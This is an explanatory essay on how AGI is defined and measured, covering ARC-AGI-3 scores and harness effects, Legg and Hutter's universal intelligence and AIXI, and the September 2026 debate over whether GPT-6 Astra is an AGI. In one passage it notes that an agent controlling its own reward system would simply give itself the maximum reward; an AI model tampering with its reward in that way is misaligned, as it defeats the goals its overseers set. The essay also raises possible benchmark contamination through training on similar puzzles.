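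Published accounts of the human baseline differ. The Decoder's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, gives it as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives it as the median number of actions among players who completed a level, from tests of about 500 members of the public. If, for example, the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 20, a system that also needed 20 would score 25% against the first baseline and 100% against the second.

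People can solve all the games, but a typical person may score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts reliable human performance above 90%. The lower figure seems more credible because it comes from records of play, though OpenAI has an interest in a low human score.

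The best models scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. The table lists official scores in chronological order, without the special arrangements that ARC Prize later introduced for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

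The rise could reflect better learning or more relevant prior knowledge. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

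Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. If he is right, training increased P in Chollet's formula, so the model needed less experience in each new game. The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects the reduced experience but not the increase in P. Counting actions measures learning efficiency well only if the players start with similar knowledge. The organisers can keep the games secret, but they cannot control what a developer trains a model on.

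### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, this second harness replaces the older part with a condensed version, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

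The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing like with like leaves the conclusion unchanged.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

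Experiments that OpenAI ran on Sol in July help explain why the harness matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also started deleting the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found a difference in the same direction.

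Learning a game requires remembering what you have found out, so a harness that deletes most of a model's reasoning interferes with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The human players kept their memories between moves, so the adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize defends it for that reason and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra does not yet do.

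Other harnesses supply knowledge of the game itself. In a test with Duke University at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-crafted harness. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out software that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports the settings and the cost. This distinction is reasonable because a strategy written by a person is part of the system's priors, while a memory that starts empty contains only what the model has learned.

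After Astra's release, Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that Opus 5 had scored 99.95% with it. ARC Prize advises against treating self-reported harness results like this one as evidence of progress towards AGI.

### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays within the range of human efficiency. It had expected machines to keep needing far more actions than people even after they could solve the games. Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand, listing the positions of objects and the moves it planned.

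ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed people on the benchmark's measure of efficiency, but it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not be proof of AGI. The foundation defines an AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games cover a small part of that range. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. Someone learning to run a school or comfort a grieving friend has neither advantage. The benchmark can reveal a gap between a system and human learning, but passing it shows only that this particular gap has closed.

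Cost also matters under a definition like Wang's. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Learning in training and learning after deployment

Suppose a language model needs an enormous amount of text to learn anything in training but, once deployed, masters an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person. Whether it learns efficiently depends on whether one counts from the start of training or from deployment. Take θ = 0.8 and G = 0.5 again, and suppose the relevant information in the training text, counting repetitions, was 50 times as long as the solution. The model retained only 0.6 of the solution and needs another 0.2 after deployment to master the game.

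If we count from the start of training, P is 0 and E is 50.2, so the result is 0.4 / 50.2, or about 0.008. If we count from deployment, P is 0.6 and E is 0.2, so the result is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The same model scores about sixty times higher when we count from deployment because we then include only what it retained from training and leave out the rest of its training experience.

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions from the first contact with a game. For both people and machines, it leaves out earlier preparation, whether that is a model's training or a person's childhood and the evolution of the human brain. But a developer can train a model on thousands of games like the public ones, whereas evolution did not prepare anyone for this benchmark. Fast adaptation after deployment is therefore stronger evidence of general learning when the task differs from anything the developer is likely to have prepared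 for.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. These definitions describe an adult's competence, while the word "intelligence" often refers to the capacity to learn. The two usually go together in people, but engineers can separate them. Drexler uses self-driving vehicles as an example of pooled experience. A central system can learn from the driving of a whole fleet, and each car can then drive well without learning on the road.

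Drexler goes further and equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities, which need not belong to a single machine. A research organisation would have this ability if its AI tools could build a specialised system for any new task, even if those systems learned nothing after training. On his account, the slow training process is part of what makes the whole organisation generally intelligent, and the efficiency of that process determines how quickly new skills become available.

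Someone forecasting when machines will take over a new kind of work should therefore measure the whole development process, including training. But before giving a deployed system a task that nobody prepared it for, a user needs to know how well it will adapt from that point on. If "AGI" refers to a machine rather than an industry, the second measurement is the relevant one. It should also test whether the system retains what it learns. A person who masters a game can usually still play it a week later, whereas a system that had to relearn the game each time would not have acquired a lasting skill, even if it adapted quickly.

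## AGI as success at goals in every computable environment

Task lists and measures of learning both require someone to choose the tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that choice by scoring an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. They were defining machine intelligence in general and set no score above which a machine counts as an AGI. But they meant a high score to require breadth, so skill at chess would add almost nothing to the score of a system like Deep Blue.

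### From goals to rewards

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. They condensed the common elements into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the rest of their work, they turn this sentence into a formula.

The sentence mentions goals, so an agent needs a way to learn what its goal is. Its designers could build the goal in, but then each agent could have only one. They could describe the goal in words, but that would exclude any agent without a good command of language, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that also applied to dogs and simple programs. Legg and Hutter instead used the animal trainer's method of giving the agent rewards, and made its goal to get as much reward as possible.

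One illustration is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, guessing one head wins half the time, and guessing either none or two wins a quarter of the time. An agent that keeps track of its rewards can learn this without being told the rules, and can change its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. One drawback, familiar from animal experiments, is that a low score may mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

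At this step, the "goals" of the informal definition become "rewards" in the formula. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this fixes the agent's goal in a narrow sense, but consider it harmless because anything can trigger a reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. In a broad sense, the goal is as flexible as before.

That is true of the goals an evaluator can set, but not of goals an agent already has. The cleaning robot with a built-in utility function would score well in an environment that rewards clean kitchens and zero in one that rewards dirty kitchens, even if it achieved its own goal equally well in both. The formula therefore measures how much reward an agent's behaviour brings, whatever the agent is pursuing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents with other utility functions, so the theory does not strictly need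 to express goals as rewards.

### Returns that never exceed 1

To compare environments, Legg and Hutter needed returns on a common scale, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Chess might give a reward of 1 for a win and nothing before it, while another environment might give ½, then ¼, then ⅛ for successive correct moves. Each environment therefore determines how much early success counts relative to late success. Legg and Hutter did not use a discount factor, which would also keep returns finite, because it would limit how far ahead an agent had reason to plan. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is about 20 steps, and for any limit, some task requires planning further ahead.

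This limit on rewards is natural for a game but odd if the environment is the whole universe, because there is no reason for the universe to limit an agent's rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that, strictly speaking, rewards don't come from the universe. In a more accurate model, a separate goal system would observe the state of the world and issue rewards, and the limit would be a property of that system. They made the goal system part of the environment for simplicity. They did not want the agent to control it, because a perfect agent would then just give itself the maximum reward.

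The environments must also be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far. They can involve chance, because a program can assign a probability of ½ to a coin landing heads even though it cannot predict the toss. Without this condition, most environments would have no finite description and no structure to learn.

### Weighting environments by their complexity

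There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question about what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Nothing in the data rules out 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that bet on the simple pattern will do better on average.

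They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it.

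Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment μ with complexity K(μ) has the weight 2^(−K(μ)). One with a complexity of 10 bits counts for about a thousandth, and one of 20 bits for about a millionth. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in μ and the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded returns. The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

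Suppose there were only three environments, each with two buttons. Agent P always presses left, and agent Q always presses right.

| Environment | Pays 1 for pressing | Complexity | Weight | P's return | Q's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left on step 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | right on step 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| C | right on steps 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | | 0.5 | 0.375 |

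Q succeeds in two environments and P in only one, but P scores higher because its one success is in the simplest environment.

Legg and Hutter argue that, with the full set of environments, the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that records which actions brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, can exploit simple patterns in many environments, so it outranks Deep Blue. It improves further if it remembers more of its history or looks more than one step ahead.

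An environment can be complex without being difficult. It might have intricate laws but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to reward good inference, even where it fails. For example, a stranger might give you $10 each time you answer "yes" but, without your knowing, plan to shoot you the thirteenth time. "Yes" is still the more intelligent answer that time, even though someone who missed the pattern might survive by answering "no".

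*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's attempt conscientious but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, however, because "no free lunch" theorems show that no method does better on average than any other over a uniform distribution of problems. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result only because its distribution is not uniform. The choice of weights therefore strongly affects which agents count as intelligent.

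### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score. AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, chooses each action in three steps.

The agent begins with a mixture of all computable environments, each with a prior weight that halves with every additional bit of complexity. After each observation and reward, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what just happened. Environments that assigned the events high probability gain weight relative to the rest, and those that assigned them zero probability drop to zero weight.

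AIXI then plans by considering every action it could take, every observation and reward that might follow, and every later action and response until the end of its lifetime, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets at m steps. It assumes that it will always choose the best action, and it averages over the environment's possible responses using the current weights. It then takes the first action of the best plan, receives the next observation and reward, and starts again.

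In the three-environment world, using the table's weights unchanged, pressing left first has an expected return of 0.5 and pressing right twice has 0.375. AIXI therefore presses left and scores 0.5, the same as P. No agent can score higher, because AIXI is defined to maximise the weighted average that the formula calculates. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that either the measure or AIXI captures intelligence.

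Nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing which of the shorter programs eventually produce it and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. Even if all the weights were known, the planning would be impossible in practice, because with just two actions and two possible responses per step, a plan 20 steps long has about a trillion branches.

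### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing this machine amounts to choosing a programming language. Suppose a different reference machine gives environments A, B and C the complexities 3, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2 and 3. P's score falls to 0.125 and Q's rises to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so Q now ranks above P even though neither agent has changed.

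AIXI's behaviour changes too if it uses the new machine for its own weights, because it then presses right. If no reward follows, it can rule out B. That leaves A with a weight of 0.125 and C with 0.5, or 20% and 80% of the remaining weight, so it presses right again. This AIXI scores 0.75, the maximum. The AIXI with the old machine still presses left and scores 0.125 on the new scale, the lowest score any agent could get.

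Any universal machine can imitate another by first running a translation program, so switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity of every string by at most a constant number of bits. A few hundred bits may be negligible for a long string. But the formula for Υ uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of 2ᶜ. In the example, c is 2 and the weights change by a factor of up to four. If c is a few hundred, that bound has no practical value, since Υ can only vary between 0 and 1.

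A small change to any reference machine is enough to undo the verdict on Deep Blue. The modified machine treats the single bit 0 as a program for chess, and if a program starts with 1, it runs the remaining bits as the original machine would. Chess now has a weight of ½, and every other environment has half its former weight. Deep Blue's score is therefore at least half its expected return in chess, which could put it above many general learners.

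Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how extreme such effects can be. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they constructed a machine that makes AIXI follow it. In the do-nothing case, about half of the prior weight belongs to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but sends it to "hell", where reward is zero forever, once it does anything else. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior because AIXI conforms to the policy to avoid hell.

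Experience does not correct this prior. While AIXI does nothing, the usual mixture and the threatening environment predict the same observations, so AIXI could test the threat only by disobeying. A small number ε determines how low the expected return from doing nothing must fall before AIXI disobeys. With ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns the threat a probability of 99% and expects a return of less than 0.01 from disobeying, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it does nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

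Whatever machine an evaluator uses for scoring, a version of AIXI that uses a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the measure's minimum. Whatever machine AIXI uses, an evaluator can choose a scoring machine that gives AIXI almost 0 and other agents almost 1. For every computable policy, including doing nothing, some scoring machine gives that policy almost the highest possible score.

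AIXI is also Pareto optimal whichever machine is used, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any choice an agent makes there is a computable environment that rewards that choice forever and punishes all others. An evaluator can therefore reverse the ranking of any two deterministic agents that would act differently after the same history, by picking a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a suitable environment.

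### Whether a natural machine would solve the problem

Legg and Hutter foresaw that rankings could depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. The machines in the 2015 proofs were designed to cause trouble, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One approach required a probability distribution over machines that would stay the same as machines imitated one another, but no such distribution exists.

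Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short translation programs. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the restriction may not exclude dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The program that lets the ordinary machine imitate the dogmatic one has to contain the policy that the dogmatic machine enforces, but it can still be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

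A commenter in the LessWrong thread *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* defends AIXI by blaming the prior. The commenter argues that an agent with a good prior explores as much as it should, and that a period of forced exploration may not save an agent with a bad prior from a later disaster. This is a fair defence of Bayesian reasoning, but it doesn't help the definition, because someone still has to say which prior is good. That means choosing a programming language, which replaces the choice of tasks that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

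Some positive results still hold. As AIXI gains experience, its estimate of the return from its own policy converges to the true value, though it may never learn about better options that it does not try. In environments where the agent can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent, an agent of this type approaches the best possible behaviour if it looks further and further ahead. The toy example reverses so easily because the first button press decides everything. If the agents could try again, a good learner would do well in all three environments on either machine.

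AIXI has no such guarantee across all computable environments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that it would learn to act optimally in all of them. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. The usual remedy is to add exploration. An agent called BayesExp explores enough that the average gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero, regardless of the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2017) called this the only known standard of optimality that is neither trivial nor subjective.

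This standard is weak, however, and few people would accept it as a description of general intelligence. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap, because even the best policy could then do no better than its own. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions even when it calculates that they will lose a great deal of reward or be very dangerous.

### Human level and limited resources

Even with an agreed reference machine, Υ would only give a system a score, and someone would have to add a cut-off to decide whether that system is an AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale. They suspected that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They saw the lack of a human standard as an advantage, since a scale like IQ, which compares a person with other people,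 would be of little use for machines that might be many orders of magnitude better. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats universal intelligence as a continuous score that should rise with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. Such a score is suited to studying progress beyond human level.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, designed a variant of AIXI that works in episodes and sometimes lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. The agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, it relies on the mentor less and less. They proved that, in any environment among its hypotheses, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. This guarantees human-level performance without needing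 a universal scale, but the level is that of one particular person, and the agent is as impractical as AIXI.

The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses, since the environment waits as long as the agent needs to choose an action. Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, by contrast, requires an agent to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter reply that this requirement is either unnecessary, because every real agent has limited resources, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They propose to study efficiency separately, as intelligence per unit of computation.

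The reply works for the word "intelligence", but it makes the measure a poor guide to what a machine could do at work, where an answer that takes a century is useless. It also means that an enormous table of stored answers can score as well as reasoning. Leike and Hutter proved that with discounted rewards a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's actions for a large enough number of initial steps. Chollet would count the table among the agent's priors and take that into account when rating the agent. Legg and Hutter do not care how an agent produces its behaviour, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They point out, though, that their measure favours agents that need little data, because slow learners miss rewards in the meantime.

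### From the definition to a test

Since K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate Υ for any real agent. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with randomness. A sequence is random, in the strict sense, if it has no regularity of any kind. No one can check for every regularity, but if we defined randomness as passing some fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal exactly and then look for good approximations. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take a step in this direction by describing an agent that meets the same weak standard as BayesExp and is computable in the limit. This means a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, but can never signal that it has finished.

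To build a test, one could run an agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure. A common substitute is Levin's complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. José Hernández-Orallo used it in the 1990s for his C-Test, which consists of letter sequences of known complexity. One of the easier items is "a, d, g, j", where the next letter is m. To make the answers less dependent on the reference machine, he kept only questions with one answer that was clearly simpler than the rest. Legg and Hutter criticised the test mainly because the subject predicts but never acts.

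Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested agents that act in environments made from random programs in a very small programming language. They had to choose this language, which serves as the reference machine, so the agents' scores depend on that choice, as the theory predicts.

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a more ambitious version in 2010, which they called an anytime test. It should work for a person, an animal or a program, fast or slow. An examiner should be able to stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test begins with very simple environments and short time limits. The environments become more complex when the subject does well and simpler when the subject does badly. Rewards range from −1 to 1 and balance out, so that an agent acting at random can expect a score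 of about 0. The test also measures real time, which answers part of the objection about resources.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also required that the subject's actions always be able to affect its later rewards. This excludes the permanent heavens and hells in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which are the environments that make the test most dependent on the reference machine, though some dependence remains.

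In 2011 a group that included both of them gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of expected returns. The two did about equally well, though Q-learning is far from general intelligence by any of the task-based definitions. Randomly generated environments are mostly small abstract puzzles without language, familiar objects or other people, so a sample of them leaves out most of what people use their intelligence for.

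## Why no criterion settles which systems are AGI

If people and Q-learning score about the same on one intelligence test, but people score far higher on another, the two tests probably measure different things. Definitions of AGI also differ in what they measure, and in the level of performance they require. Applying them to a few hard cases shows where they classify the same system differently.

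Three of the cases below are real: an average adult, GPT-4 as an early large language model, and GPT-6 Astra as a current one. AIXI is a mathematical ideal. The philosopher Ned Block imagined another case, a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. The table lists every conversation of up to an hour that someone could type, with a sensible reply at each turn, and the machine prints the reply stored next to the conversation so far. Nobody could build it, because 26 letters and a space already allow 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The last case is a company that owns thousands of specialised programs, for tasks such as tax returns, X-rays and chess, and a dispatcher that sends each task to the right program.

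A system passes on performance if it matches a well-educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. It passes on learning if it meets ARC Prize's definition, which requires that it can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Legg and Hutter's measure has no pass mark, so the last column gives an estimated score.

| Case | Performance | Learning | Goals in every computable environment |
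|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | probably fails | passes, if "a human" means a typical one | unknown, perhaps not far above simple learning programs |
| GPT-4 | fails, with 27% | fails | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | unclear; GPT-5 scored 57% | good evidence on unfamiliar games; fails if its training counts | unknown |
| Block's lookup table | passes on tasks in text | fails | low, but near the maximum if the table holds AIXI's actions instead |
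| AIXI | fails at first, may pass with experience | may pass if computation is free | the highest possible |
| Company of programs | passes if it has a program for every task | fails unless it can also build new programs | low unless it can also build new programs |

The average adult probably fails the performance criterion, because full marks require proficiency in everything from calculus to general knowledge. The learning criterion, if "any skill a human can" is read strictly, would also exclude most of us, since few people could become chess grandmasters however long they practised. It is coherent to set machines a standard that most people miss, but "human-level" then describes the combined abilities of a population, which hardly any individual has.

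Block's table is a problem for anyone who judges learning by behaviour alone. If a user explained a new card game halfway through the hour, the table would already contain good moves for the rest of the conversation, and a tester who saw only the replies would wrongly conclude that the machine had learned to play. The tester could avoid this mistake by applying Chollet's measure, but would have to find out what is inside the machine to do so.

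### Where the disagreement comes from

One reason is that the term "AGI" is vague. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, and everyone agrees that a system at human level on all of them is an AGI. Failing just one task doesn't seem enough to disqualify a system. But if one task never makes the difference, a system at human level on 99 tasks qualifies, so does one at 98, and so on down to a system that can't do any of them. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. At least one step in the argument must be wrong, but no particular step looks wrong. Morris and colleagues' requirement of "most" tasks would put the line at 51, but there is no special difference in intelligence between a system that meets the standard on 50 tasks and one that meets it on 51.

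This kind of vagueness doesn't affect the ends of the scale. A pocket calculator is not an AGI on any sensible threshold, and a machine that does all 100 tasks is an AGI if the list is good. Researchers could also remove the vagueness by agreeing on a threshold, as many countries do when they set the age of adulthood at 18.

Agreeing on a threshold would not settle the hard cases, however, because the definitions rank them in different orders. Block's table ranks above the average adult on performance in text but below the adult on learning. Moving the pass marks can change what qualifies under each definition, but it cannot remove this reversal, which occurs because the definitions measure different properties.

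Uneven abilities cause a similar problem within a single definition. According to figures collected by the AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. A good office assistant might show the opposite pattern. Someone has to decide how much each ability counts, or set a minimum for each, before either can be called ahead overall.

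People also disagree about whether to judge a system by what it has done or by what it could do. AIXI, for example, cannot answer a question in English before its first observation, but it may later learn to. A company's safeguards can also create a gap between the two. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that both released versions of Astra block its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A tester using the public version would therefore record failures on tasks that the underlying model can do.

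Finally, applying any criterion requires deciding what counts as one system. A hospital can remove an appendix and read a brain scan, but that doesn't mean a single nurse can do both. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra had generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra alone with abilities spread over several systems.

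The notes a model keeps between steps are harder to classify. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning rather than one that writes things down. Brockman considered this an implementation detail. He cared whether the system could learn from its user and adapt, not whether it stored its memories in the network's weights or on a scratchpad.

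A workable rule is to count parts as one system if they work together without a person having to choose between them. Under this rule, Astra and its notes are one system, and so is the company of programs with its dispatcher. Astra and the unreleased model are two systems unless someone connects them. The rule determines only what counts as one system, so the company of programs could still meet a performance criterion and fail a learning criterion.

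### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

All these disagreements surfaced in September 2026. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before Astra's release, Brockman called AGI a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but it had not happened that way. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

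He was bolder when he briefed reporters on 3 September. Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the moment "might be about this model". According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Constantin, he left readers to decide for themselves, then gave his own view: "I think we're there." But the company's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

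OpenAI has two definitions that could have served as a test. Constantin gives one, systems "generally smarter than humans", which is hardly more precise than the term it defines. The Charter's definition is more useful because it requires both autonomy and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports progress on autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% in 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored only 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office work and failed more than half of AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results cannot show whether Astra outperforms people on them, let alone at most economically valuable work.

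Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. He had made a similar claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang added the caveat that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). He did not mention this test in September. TechSpot reports that he had also dismissed the AGI milestone as senseless on a recent earnings call.

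Brockman shared Huang's post and repeated that the world was entering the AGI era, whichever model people thought had started it. Marcus objected within hours. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, since his company sells the chips, but that isn't evidence that his claim is false.

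Marcus's own standard was a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They had said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, and Marcus judged that Astra could do one or two. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Roytburg describes the list as an attempt to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay.

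The consultancy Forrester makes a related criticism in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had helped to develop the definition with ten domains, but he answered Huang with a list on which several tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a fair criticism of the list, but Marcus had another argument that does not depend on it. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he held that good results on particular benchmarks do not show that a system can cope generally, even if Astra is much better at programming.

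On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the anytime test of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. For the Turing test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Much of the dispute was therefore about untested abilities that Astra might have.

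Goertzel, one of three researchers who gave Musser their views a week later, had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster. Because Goertzel is an expert, that would be high praise under most definitions of human-level performance. He objected that the system lacked a creative spark, which few of those definitions measure separately.

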